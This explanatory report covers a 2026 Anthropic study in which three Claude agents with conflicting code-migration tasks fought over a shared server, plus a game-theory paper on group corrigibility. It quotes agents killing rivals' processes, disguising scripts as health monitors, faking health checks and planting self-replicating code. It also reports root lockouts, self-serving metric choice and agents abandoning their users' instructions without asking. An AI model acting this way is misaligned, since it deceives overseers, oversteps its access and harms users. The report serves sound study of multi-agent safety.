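# The AI agent turf war: Anthropic's August 2026 study of agents in conflict

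## AI agents on shared systems, and the study of August 2026

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a computer's command line, to carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. As people delegate more work to agents, the agents increasingly share servers, codebases and markets, where each may be acting for someone different. In August 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published experiments on how agents behave in these shared settings. In the best known of them, researchers told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. They took one another for saboteurs and fought over the server, a conflict that Anthropic called a "turf war".

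### How an agent acts on a computer

An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or restart a server by itself. Other software, which developers call scaffolding, passes text to the model, picks out the commands in its output, runs them and feeds back the results. What an agent can do depends heavily on what the scaffolding connects it to. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shwartz, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2026) connected their agents to a lasting memory, email accounts, the chat service Discord, file systems and a command line. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks using and attacking the agents to look for failures that arise when a language model has these tools and some freedom to use them.

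Claude Code is Anthropic's scaffolding for programming work, and the three agents in the turf war ran in it. Developers can use it in the terminal, a window for typing commands to a computer. Suppose a developer asks it why a website has become slow. Claude Code sends the request to the model along with a description of the available tools. The model outputs a command, such as one that lists the programs running on the machine. Claude Code runs the command, adds the list to the text and sends it all back to the model, which outputs another command, such as one that opens a log file. This repeats until the agent has found the fault, changed a setting and restarted the site. Depending on the settings, the developer approves some of these steps or none.

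The growing text, with the instructions at the top and every command and result below, is the agent's context. It is the only information the agent has apart from what the model learned in training. Anthropic's *Release notes* say that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the older models in the August study, launched with room for a context of a million tokens (words or pieces of words).

A company can run many copies of one model at once. Each running copy, called an instance, has its own instructions and its own record of what it has seen. Anthropic's August study, *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), names only three things that distinguish one agent from another: the context, the scaffolding and the underlying model. In the turf war, all three agents had the same model and scaffolding, so they differed only in their contexts. At the outset, the only difference in context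 was the language each agent was ordered to use.

Instances of one model tend to act alike in similar situations, far more so than people would, but they cannot see one another's contexts, including what each user asked for. One instance learns of another only through traces on the shared system, such as a changed file, a message, or a program it did not start. The other instance's instructions may contain a sensible reason for a change, but the first instance cannot see them.

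A swarm is a group of agents that work in the same environment at the same time. The term applies whether or not they cooperate well or share a goal.

### Accounts, processes and shared code

A virtual machine is a computer that exists in software. One physical computer can host many virtual machines, each with its own files, accounts and running programs, so a mistake on one normally doesn't affect the others. Researchers often give agents virtual machines for this reason. In the turf war, each of the three agents had its own virtual machine, and the program they all had to rewrite was on a fourth.

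Anyone who uses such a machine works through a user account, which determines what they may read, change and run. An ordinary account controls its own files and little else. Root access gives full administrative control of the computer, including the power to lock other users' accounts, delete their login keys or remove their privileges. Unix-like systems, the usual kind on servers, can also let an ordinary account run a single command with root's powers through a program called sudo. If several users have that permission, each can take it away from the others, which gives an advantage to whoever does so first.

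A process is a running program. The same program can run as several processes at once, and each process belongs to an account. Users can stop their own processes, and root can stop anyone's. Users can also list the running processes by name, but the names are unreliable because whoever starts a process can call it almost anything. System administrators routinely use processes that only monitor other processes and restart them if they stop, which can bring back a web server within seconds. Two users who each want a different server running can use the same technique to undo each other's work indefinitely.

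A codebase is the set of files from which developers build a piece of software. Because many people may be changing it at once, they seldom edit the common version directly. A developer works on a separate copy and then opens a pull request, a proposed change that someone must merge into the common version before it takes effect. If two pull requests change the same lines in different ways, the conflict shows up at this stage, and someone has to reconcile them or abandon one. The procedure is slow, but it exposes disagreements before they do damage. On a live server, users with root access can make changes without this step, and each command can override the one before it.

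### Agents as tools and agents as peers

Large numbers of agents already work together without trouble when a lead agent directs the others. The lead agent writes a prompt, hands it to a second agent, usually called a subagent, and receives a response or a finished file. For the lead agent, this is much like running any other command, with a defined input and output. The subagent has no purpose beyond the prompt, and the lead agent is clearly the one that decides. Hawley reports in *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.8 With Coding, Agentic AI Upgrades* that Claude Code can run hundreds of subagents in parallel on a large software task. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's strongest generally available model, puts the figure for that model at hundreds "or even more than a thousand".

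We can learn little from such numbers about what agents do when nobody has put one of them in charge. Agents may also meet as long-lived peers, each with its own goals and habits, and with no clear hierarchy between them. Anthropic wrote in August that current agents struggle in this situation. An agent has to infer a peer's behaviour, allow for it and sometimes negotiate over it, rather than make a request and get back a tidy result, and the peer may be doing the same.

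Peers of this sort are becoming common because different people each have their own agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a food-delivery service that lets several people's agents add to one group order. It also cites a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Claude Code would write at least 20% of daily commits (saved changes to code) by the end of 2026. Two developers on one project may then have two agents in one codebase, each following its own user's request. Paliskara and colleagues built four simulated settings of this kind, and in all four the group did worse when every user had a separate agent than when a single agent served everyone. Their work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so it is not fully independent of the August study. They also tested models from OpenAI and Alibaba, however, and the problem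 is evidently not limited to Claude.

### The study

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which probes the company's models for dangerous abilities and unexpected failures, published *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* on Anthropic's website on 13 August 2026. The study was prompted by Anthropic's view that agents could plausibly come to interact with one another more often than people interact with each other or with agents, and that this could happen before anyone understands what makes such interactions go well. The post gives no timeline for this.

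The experiments differ mainly in how much the agents' work affects one another. In one, 45 agents hunted for security flaws in open-source software, and an agent that missed a flaw did not harm the others' work. In another, swarms of up to 80 agents built a computer game, so their code had to fit together. Several smaller trials tested how similar the agents' choices were. In one of these, agents flooded a job queue with requests, and in another, supposed competitors in a pricing game fixed prices. Two more trials tested whether an agent notices that a source is lying and whether a group will listen to the one member who has the decisive fact. The three agents in the turf war affected one another most, because they could not all succeed.

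The study is a research post, a looser form than a technical paper. It covers about ten experiments in a few pages, with charts and short excerpts from what the agents wrote. Some findings have more support than others. The test of group judgement used 400 runs for each model and the turf war used 120, but the most striking figures for the flooded queue come from a single run. Anthropic presents the study as early evidence, meant to start a conversation about the risks. All the agents were Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that agents in the wider world will presumably be more mixed.

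### The models

Six Claude models matter for the results. Anthropic sells its models in families, and the more capable families are slower and more expensive. Of the three families in the study, Sonnet is the cheapest and fastest, Opus is more capable, and Mythos is the most capable. Within a family, a higher version number means a later model, but version numbers do not compare well across families, and a later release is not always more capable.

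| Model | Release in 2026 | Newest model in the same family by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | Opus 5.5 (22 September) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February | Sonnet 5.5 (28 September) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early April, to selected organisations | Mythos 5.2 (9 November) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | Opus 5.5 (22 September) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June, to selected organisations | Mythos 5.2 (9 November) |
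| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June | Sonnet 5.5 (28 September) |

The two orders differ mainly because of Mythos Preview. Anthropic at first judged it too dangerous for general release and distributed it only within strict limits, according to deeplearning.ai's *Behold Mythos!*. Opus 4.8 came out about seven weeks later, but Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026) reported that it lagged behind Mythos in performance. Sonnet 5 is the latest of the six but not the strongest. Willison's *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's assessment that it comes close to Opus 4.8 at a lower price, and also quotes its safety documentation, which ranks Sonnet 5 below Opus 4.8 and far below Mythos 5 on cybersecurity tasks. The cybersecurity ranking is relevant to the turf war because locking accounts and disguising processes are cybersecurity skills. The rough order from weakest to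 strongest is therefore Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 close together.

On 9 June Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with the same capabilities and added safety filters. The study names Mythos 5, which lacks those filters. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) describes Fable 5 as the first widespread release of a model from this more powerful tier. Anthropic has continued the pairing, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two newest models are one underlying model with different safeguards.

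Not every experiment included every model. The search for security flaws compared only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and the game-building swarms used the other models but not Mythos 5. This makes it hard to say which model works best with other agents overall.

Newer models have since replaced all six. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, not quite three weeks before the post, which reports no results for it. Opus 5.5 then replaced Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 on most work, and Fable 5.1 is also newer than any model in the study. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that scores models across many benchmarks, ranks Opus 4.6 second among 155 models at its release in February and 37th among 240 by late in the year.

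The older models still work, however. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's list of what it still supports, showed five of the six as active in early December 2026. Anthropic deprecated the sixth, Mythos Preview, on the day its successor came out; it still functions, but the company no longer recommends it. An outside group could therefore repeat the turf war with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.8 and compare the results with those of the current models. It would first need Anthropic's permission to use Mythos 5.

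## Three agents, one program: how the conflict escalated

The turf war started with a common software job. Anthropic's researchers asked the agents to migrate a Python backend to another programming language. A backend is the part of an application that runs on a server and answers requests from a website or an app. Migrating it means writing a new program that does everything the old one did, then running it in place of the old one.

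Claude models are good at migrating code. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* that its developers had migrated ten code packages in a month, some of them hundreds of thousands of lines long. One developer, Mike Krieger, turned a Python codebase into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. He used hundreds of agents, three rounds of review in which agents looked for faults, and a final check that the new program matched the old. Those agents were all working towards a result that one person had chosen, whereas each agent in the turf war was working towards a different result.

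### The set-up

In each episode the researchers started three instances of the same model in Claude Code, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held a Python backend, and they told one agent to migrate it to Rust, another to migrate it to Go and the third to migrate it to TypeScript. Any of these would be a sensible choice, since Rust and Go programs usually run much faster than Python ones and many developers already use TypeScript for the part of a website that runs in the browser. An agent that saw only its own instruction had little reason to suspect a problem.

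The researchers did not tell the instances about one another at the start. They then watched for four hours. They ran 120 episodes for each model, so the results for one model come from 360 instances. All the instances in an episode ran the same model, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if, say, Mythos 5 met Sonnet 4.6 on the same server.

The agents had separate user accounts with administrator rights on the fourth machine. Anthropic does not describe the accounts directly, but one Mythos Preview instance refers in its reasoning to the other agents' accounts as "u2" and "u3", and notes that it has root access and could take away their sudo rights. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog post about the study, points out that the researchers granted these rights and set up no way for the agents to talk, whereas agents in the search for security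 flaws and the game-building experiment had a shared forum. The agents in the turf war could still leave messages in files or in the notes attached to saved code changes, and in some episodes they eventually did.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), a paper on coding agents that serve different programmers, offers a useful way to describe a set-up like this, based on when each agent acts, what it can see of the others' work, whether it can exchange messages, and how the separate changes become one final program. In the turf war, the agents acted at the same time, saw only the changes on the fourth machine, and had no ready-made way to exchange messages. Anthropic mentions no rule for combining their work. As far as its account shows, the latest change stood until another agent replaced it.

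### Why only one agent could succeed

The new Rust, Go and TypeScript versions of the program can sit in separate folders on one machine without trouble, but they conflict when one has to go into service. A website sends its requests to a particular address, and a server normally lets only one program at a time answer there.

According to 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, an agent completes its task only if its code ends up running in production, the live system that users rely on. Anthropic does not state this condition explicitly, but it calls the objectives contradictory, and the agent reasoning it published is consistent with the condition. The Mythos Preview instance calls the server "prod", short for production, and a Mythos 5 instance looks for a "legitimate cutover", the switch from an old version to a new one.

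Agents can settle many conflicts over a shared machine by taking turns. In the *SCARCE* experiment (2026), coding agents with private deadlines and limited budgets all need time on the same machine. They negotiate for it and develop norms about who gets access while they continue programming. Taking turns would not have helped in the turf war, because a backend that alternated between Rust and Go would have satisfied none of the three instructions.

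The agents' instructions contradicted each other, so at least two of the agents were going to fail at their task, however well they behaved. Only someone with authority over the instructions could properly resolve the contradiction, by choosing a language. At first, no agent knew there was a contradiction to report.

### From unexplained changes to a suspected saboteur

Anthropic has not published a minute-by-minute record of any episode, but for the agent with the Rust instruction, one probably begins something like this. The agent writes its version, stops the Python program, starts the new one and sends it a test request, which returns the right answer. Some minutes later the agent tests again, and the answer comes from a program it did not write. Its own process has stopped, and a file it edited has changed. Nothing in its context, which holds one instruction and a long record of its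 own work, explains what happened.

According to Anthropic, all the models it tested quickly assumed that others were deliberately impeding their work. 新智元 similarly reports that when the agents found a service they had just started was gone, all three concluded that someone was making trouble. The service could also have disappeared because an automatic job restored an older version, a colleague was working on the same server, or another agent had a different instruction.

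A lost change is weak evidence of sabotage, because agents that share a goal can also overwrite each other's work. An engineering post by Anthropic describes a team of agents building a compiler together, a program that turns code into a form a computer can run. They worked side by side easily while there were many separate faults to fix. Compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, was instead one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, though none was trying to obstruct the rest.

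The agents were right that another agent was undoing their work and would do it again, but they were wrong about its motive. Their natural response, restoring their own work, would have made that error harder to notice. When the Rust agent restores its version, the Go agent loses its work a second time, which looks far more deliberate than the first. The Go agent then restores its own version, which gives the Rust agent the same evidence against it. Each can keep finding signs of hostility this way, although each is only trying to finish a migration. Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher quoted in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, similarly said that agents with overlapping tasks could cause a security incident "simply because neither understands the intent or authority of the other".

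Another expert in that article, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, compared the agents with a human developer, who would message a colleague and perhaps take days to settle the matter. The comparison is a little unfair because the agents had no chat program, but any of them could have left a question in a file on the server before doing anything drastic.

Krell also said that the agents went from a clash over code to self-replicating malware "in four hours". Four hours was the length of an episode, and the escalation was often much faster. Anthropic does not say when the first sabotage occurred, but Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled most of their episodes within two hours, so any fighting in those episodes took no longer than that.

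### How defence became attack

Anthropic writes that the agents began to sabotage others while protecting their own contributions, but does not say which came first. The two are hard to distinguish on a server with room for only one version.

The mildest form of protection is a watchdog, a process that restarts a server when it stops. In the turf war, a plain watchdog would often fail because a rival's program would already be using the server's address. The watchdog would have to stop that program first. An agent would need to add only a line or two to make a script that protected its own work also kill a rival's program. Anthropic reports that agents did write scripts that found and killed competing processes in a loop.

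Once two agents have such scripts, the fight continues by itself, and the service both agents were supposed to improve becomes unreliable or unusable. To get ahead, an agent has to target the rival's script as well as its backend. The rival then has a reason to hide its script or make sure it comes back after deletion. If deleted scripts keep coming back, an agent can target the account that creates them.

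新智元 ranks the tactics roughly by severity, with the killing scripts as the mildest, self-replicating code in the middle and lockouts as the most severe. The ranking is reasonable, but it is the outlet's own. Anthropic says that the malware became "increasingly aggressive" but does not claim that every episode followed the same stages. It also warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly, so an agent with root access might skip much of this sequence and use a lockout early.

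### Disguises and self-replicating code

Two of the published excerpts are about concealment. In one, an Opus 4.8 instance is choosing a name for its killing script. It expects its rivals to search for the script by name, so it decides to combine "an innocuous base name" with a new random label each time. A comment in the script reads "pretend to be a system health monitor".

By this point the instance was predicting the other side's next move and preparing for it. The disguise was meant to fool the other agents, but it would work just as well on a human administrator. An administrator who logged in to find out why the backend kept failing would see what looked like a routine monitoring tool, and might well leave it running.

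The Opus 4.6 excerpt describes a more elaborate plan, which relied on the health check, a short request for a running program's status. The TypeScript agent evidently had a watchdog that used this check to find out whether the backend in service was its own. The Opus 4.6 instance, which was working on the Rust version, planned to have its backend answer "typescript", "so the TS watchdog thinks it's the TS backend (camouflage)". If this worked, the watchdog would leave the Rust program alone, and the TypeScript agent's checks would all pass even though its program was not in service. Any person who relied on the same check would get the wrong answer too. The excerpt contains only the plan, and Anthropic does not say whether the instance carried it out.

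The same excerpt shows that by then this instance had learned that a rival existed, that the rival wanted a TypeScript backend, and how the rival was guarding it. This was enough to suggest that the rival was an agent with a different instruction, but the instance used the information to plan a better deception. In other episodes, agents recognised that their instructions conflicted, which allowed them to stop fighting.

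Anthropic also reports that agents deployed malicious code disguised as another agent's. With three agents on one server, the disguise could both protect the culprit and direct retaliation at an innocent agent. Suppose the Go agent plants a script that appears to belong to the TypeScript agent, and the script stops the Rust backend. The Rust agent would probably retaliate against the TypeScript agent, which would then have to work out why it was attacked. Anthropic does not say whether any agent retaliated against the wrong rival.

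The tactic that drew the most attention was self-replicating malware, which SecurityWeek put in its headline, *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. Anthropic uses the word "malware" but gives no technical description, and it does not report that anything spread beyond the machines in the experiment. 新智元 describes code that regenerated when another agent removed it and changed its name to avoid detection. If that is accurate, the code copied itself to survive on a contested server, whereas a computer worm copies itself to spread from one machine to the next. Such code would still be a serious problem on a real server, because an administrator could delete it and then find it running again under another name.

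### The lockout and the "real colleagues"

All these tactics are ways to fight over which program runs. In a lockout, an agent uses root access to lock a rival out of its account. The rival then can't restore its version and may not be able to do anything else on the machine, including unrelated work. Any person using the same account would lose access too.

In one excerpt, a Mythos Preview instance considers this step. It could remove the other two accounts' administrative rights or change the keys they use to log in, which would stop them from deploying their versions. The instance calls the idea "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighs it against the alternative, "an infinite deploy war that makes prod unusable".

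So the instance had seen the main objection to a lockout before doing anything, and it weighed that objection against the harm of a broken server. Its argument for the lockout has some merit, since three agents that keep replacing one another's programs leave everyone without a working backend. But the instance was one of those three agents, and it could have ended its part in the conflict by leaving the server alone. It could also have asked a person to decide. Neither option appears in the lines that Anthropic published, though either may have come up later in the same reasoning.

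What the instance meant by "real colleagues" is unclear. It may have taken the other accounts for people on the same team. The word "real" could also mean that it was unsure and was considering how a lockout would affect any people behind the accounts. On either reading, it had considered that it might harm someone and still had not ruled out the lockout.

新智元 goes further, writing that the model knew this was wrong, found a fine-sounding justification and then turned to root access. The excerpt does not support the last claim, because it ends mid-comparison, before the model makes any decision. Anthropic reports that Mythos-class models often locked out other agents before resolving the conflict productively. A lockout would therefore not have been unusual, but it is unknown whether this instance carried one out.

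The Opus excerpts contain no such hesitation, but they are only a few lines long. Anthropic also chose them to illustrate deception, so they can't establish that the Opus models gave less thought to their rivals than Mythos Preview did.

### What Anthropic has not published

The study does not include the turf war's full prompts and transcripts or a count of how often the agents used each tactic. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* noted three days after the study was published that there was also no formal paper, appendix or code. Anthropic appears to have released none of this by early December 2026. In November, Paliskara and colleagues released the code and three of the test environments from their own experiments, which do not include the turf war's materials.

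The prompts matter most. "Migrate this backend to Rust" leaves an agent free to stop when it finds someone else at work. An instruction to make sure the Rust version is running after four hours, whatever happens, would make a fight more likely. Readers also don't know whether the researchers told the agents that the server was in production, mentioned colleagues, or said anything about when to use root access. Mythos Preview's references to "prod" and "real colleagues" could have come from the prompt or from the model itself.

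The study gives no count of tactics, so we can't tell how typical the worst behaviour was. Anthropic says that it consistently saw a turf war and that every model engaged in sabotage, but self-replicating malware could have appeared in most episodes or only a few. Lockouts are a partial exception, because one chart marks the episodes that ended by force and some in which an agent reversed a lockout and the three then agreed a truce. No chart marks killing scripts, disguises or malware.

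The transcripts would settle some disputes about what the agents did afterwards. Krell told TechRadar that they did not report their malicious actions to their operators. Anthropic's text does not include this claim. According to the text, in many of the episodes that ended well, the agents apologized in files or in the notes to their code changes, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. Only the transcripts could show how candid these confessions were and whether agents that won by force ever made one. An outside group repeating the experiment would also have to write its own prompts, and if its agents behaved better or worse than Anthropic's, the wording could be the reason.

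## How the conflicts ended: lockout, withdrawal, truce and contest

Anthropic recorded one of four outcomes for each episode of the turf war. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out. It ended by passivity if all but one agent refused to continue. It ended in a truce if all three agreed on a resolution, such as standing down together. If none of this happened within four hours, the episode counted as not settled.

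These categories describe how the fighting stopped, and readers can infer little from them about what the users got. A lockout and a withdrawal both leave one agent in control of the server, which then runs the version in the language of whichever agent fought hardest or longest. A truce can leave any of the three new versions running, or the old Python program. Someone who checked only which program was answering requests at the end could not tell a lockout from a truce.

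Withdrawal is better than the word "passivity" suggests, because an agent that gives up and refuses to escalate does no further damage. But its user still has an unfinished migration and needs to know why, and the rival agent that kept fighting achieves its goal. Anthropic's definition does not distinguish between an agent that explains itself before leaving and one that just stops.

### Results by model

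Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes (about 118 of 120), the only exact share that Anthropic states in words. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the two oldest models in the study, ended by force or never settled. 송 (2026) reports in a Korean news article, *클로드 에이전트 3개 붙이자 자가복제 악성코드로 서로 공격*, that these two had the strongest tendency to settle matters by force.

The models also differed in speed. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled most of their episodes within two hours, half the time allowed. Dozens of episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were still unresolved at the four-hour limit, so it is unclear how long those conflicts would have lasted. Some of the agents may have been close to an agreement, while others might have continued until someone switched them off.

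A quick end to a conflict matters to anyone who needs the server, but it is less useful as evidence that the agents behaved well. An agent with root access can lock out two rivals with a few commands, which may take less time than finding out what they want and negotiating with them.

None of these figures can be used to predict how often agents will make peace in ordinary use. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* points out that contradictory tasks and root access rarely occur together in normal work. The 98% applies to conflicts already under way between three copies of Mythos 5.

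### Lockouts that became truces

The truce figure also overstates how peaceful the Mythos models were. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent ended the conflict by force, then reversed the lockout, and the agents agreed a truce. Anthropic counts these episodes as truces because that is how they finally ended, and marks them with grey lines on its chart of resolution times.

If the Go agent removed its two rivals' access after 40 minutes, restored it half an hour later and then agreed to stand down with them, the run would go into the same category as one in which the agents found each other's notes after ten minutes and stopped at once. The category therefore doesn't show that two agents were unable to work on the server for half an hour. Anthropic doesn't report how many lockouts were reversed. It mentions "some runs" in a chart caption, but writes in the main text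 that Mythos-class models "often" lock out other agents before they resolve a conflict productively.

A reversed lockout is still much better than a permanent one. The agent had won, and it gave up its advantage even though its rivals could no longer force it to. But the talks that followed were not quite between equals, since the other two had just seen what it could do to them. Every model that Anthropic tested engaged in sabotage. The 98% is the share of conflicts that ended in agreement, and many of those agreements followed behaviour that would get a human administrator dismissed.

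Anthropic concludes that cooperativeness, which it calls prosociality, is separate from a model's other capabilities, and that a more capable model is not necessarily better coordinated. Its results seem to suggest otherwise, since the most capable of the six models reached a truce almost every time and the two weakest did worst. Anthropic is still cautious because the reversed lockouts show that the strongest models still used force, although they were much better at ending a conflict afterwards.

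Six models from one company are too few to show that the two traits are independent, but they do support the claim that a highly capable model may still use force first. A company that chose its agents by the truce figure alone would miss this.

### How the agents made peace

Anthropic reports that in the episodes that ended in a truce, agents whose work kept disappearing came to recognise that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. The evidence for this was often already on the server. If an agent translating a program into Rust finds a complete, working Go version, it can infer that somebody asked for one.

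The agents then had to tell one another, which they did through commit messages (notes attached to code changes) and Markdown files (plain text with simple formatting). Each agent was already checking the shared files to see what its rivals had done, so a note left there had a good chance of being read. In many of these episodes the agents apologised, explained the conflict, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene.

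Removing the code was probably the hardest part. An agent that deletes its killing script first is defenceless if the others keep theirs. By this stage the agents also had reason to distrust what they found on the server, since a note offering peace could be another disguise. Deleting the script is more convincing than an apology because the others can check it by listing the running processes and seeing whether their own program stays up.

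One Opus 4.8 instance wrote that its peers had acted with integrity, then added, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," meaning a background process that it had disguised. The admission is useful because a person who read it would know that a disguised process had been on the server and which agent had put it there. Unless the instance was being generous to its peers, the admission also suggests that the three agents in an episode did not always behave equally badly, even though they were copies of one model.

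Of all the endings, a truce with a request for human help comes closest to solving the problem. The agents stop the damage and leave the choice of language to someone who may be entitled to make it. Anthropic's account ends with the request and includes no human reply, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents would have accepted a decision that went against them.

### The performance contest

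In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents proposed a tournament to choose the language themselves. They tested the application's performance in each language and let the winner have the codebase. Anthropic calls this an emergent behaviour, meaning nobody had told the agents to do it.

The published excerpt comes from the Rust agent's reasoning before the contest. The agent proposes that all parties agree on "an objective, verifiable criterion". It notes that Rust will probably win such a contest, and calls the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also describes the contest as constructive and as its best honest way to get the Rust version into service.

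The prediction was sensible because Rust compiles to machine code and manages memory without the periodic clean-up that Go and TypeScript programs need while they run, so it tends to do well on speed and memory use. But a company whose website already uses TypeScript can maintain the whole application in one language, and Go is relatively easy for new developers to learn. A performance test measures neither advantage, though either may be why a user chose that language.

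According to Anthropic, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral enough for the others to accept but would probably favour Rust. One reasoning trace contains a warning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", or picking a measure because it gives the result one wants. The warning is about how the choice would look to the other agents, not whether it was fair.

Calling this a fraud would be too harsh. Speed is a normal thing to test in a backend, and a human contractor who suggests a test they expect to win is not lying. The Go and TypeScript agents were also copies of the same model, so they presumably knew as much about Rust's speed as the Rust agent did. They may have accepted a contest they expected to lose because it gave them an orderly way out of the conflict. The Rust agent had replaced sabotage with negotiation, which was a large improvement, but the excerpt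 shows that it was still trying to get its own language into service.

After losing, the Go and TypeScript agents "gracefully concede codebase ownership to the Rust agent", in Anthropic's words. 송 reports that all three had agreed beforehand to step down if they lost. Anthropic calls this agreement a commitment device, which binds parties in advance to a result they may not like. To keep the agreement, the two losing agents gave up their users' instructions.

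### Whether the contest was a success

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* concludes that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed. The agents' agreement left out what two of the three users had asked for, and those users had no part in making it. The post attributes the failure to the agents deciding that the job was finished, a decision that belonged to the users and that nobody had authorized the agents to make.

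The agents' conduct can reasonably be defended. Two of the three instructions were bound to fail, and the contest used measurements to decide which backend stayed in service. Unlike a lockout, it left nobody without access. The users had given their agents a task to carry out without constant supervision, and an agent that stops to ask about every obstacle is of limited use.

To settle the choice between three languages, two agents abandoned their goal. Users would have had little to complain about if the agents had instead found another route to it, which is the usual way to overcome an obstacle. The choice probably wasn't urgent. The Python program had presumably been doing the job before the agents arrived, so they could have put it back in service, written down the results of the contest and waited for someone to choose. This would have kept the benefits of the contest and left the decision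 with people.

The contest may also be harder to notice than a fight. An administrator will eventually look into a server that keeps failing, but a fast new Rust backend gives no sign of trouble. The user who wanted TypeScript might learn about the change only when they try to edit the code. An honest report from the losing agent would solve much of this problem, but the agents' agreement did not depend on one.

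In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson asks how readily agents will abandon their own task for one that a group assigns to them. Anderson is a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can work together safely. The question applies directly to the two losers. Agents that defer strongly to a group make large-scale collusion more likely. Anderson was writing mainly about agents developed by OpenAI that helped one another with a cyberattack, but the trade-off is the same. The turf war will continue if a TypeScript agent never gives way, but an agent that gives way too easily can't be relied on to represent its user.

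### Corrigible agents and incorrigible groups

Anthropic describes the contest as part of a broader trade-off in which autonomy brings benefits but reduces oversight and corrigibility. Corrigibility is an AI system's readiness to let the people responsible for it stop, correct or redirect it. Nobody ordered the agents in the contest to stop, so none of them disobeyed such an order, but the three together made a decision that belonged to their users. This raises the question of whether agents that defer to a person when working alone will also do so in a group.

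*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows mathematically that they may not. It starts from the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an older model with one agent and one human. The agent can act at once, wait for the human's approval, or switch itself off. Acting has some value *u* to the human, which may be negative, and switching off is worth zero. Only the human knows *u*, and will usually approve a good action and block a bad one. Waiting therefore protects the agent from making a harmful mistake, and an agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as the other two options.

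The human sometimes makes mistakes too, which gives the agent a reason not to wait. Suppose the agent's beliefs about *u* follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the human is. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent is corrigible, meaning it defers to the human, exactly when μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. If σ and β are both 1, the limits are −0.5 and 0.5. The range widens when the agent is less sure and narrows when it thinks the human is more error-prone. Outside the range, the agent either goes ahead by itself or drops the action.

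When a second agent is added, the group is corrigible if two conditions hold. First, "everyone waits" must be a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Second, in every Nash equilibrium, each agent must find waiting at least as good as its other options.

In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. Acting means launching a campaign despite the manager's power to stop it. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the joint value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ and β both 1. The table shows each agent's expected value for every combination, with agent 1's figure first.

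| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 has a higher expected value from waiting (0.49) than from acting (0.48), and the same is true with the roles reversed, so each agent is corrigible alone. But if both are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching its campaign. Agent 2's expected value is then 0.03 if it waits and 0.10 if it launches, so it launches too. Agent 1 then has no reason to go back, because its expected value is −0.18 if it waits and −0.10 if it acts. Both agents end up bypassing the manager, with lower expected values than if both had waited.

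An agent has reason to act first because waiting would leave the manager free to run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to do harm. The first step in the example depends on a difference of only 0.02, and 0.48 is just within the limit of 0.5. But Agrawal and colleagues report finding the same effect with many other ways of combining the two values.

They also identify an exception. A group of corrigible agents, however large, is always corrigible if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. The other agent's action then adds the same amount to each of an agent's options, so it cannot affect that agent's choice. Small departures from this are enough to break the result. For example, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action is corrigible alone. If acting together adds 0.15, its expected contribution rises to 0.55 when the other agent acts, and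 it stops waiting.

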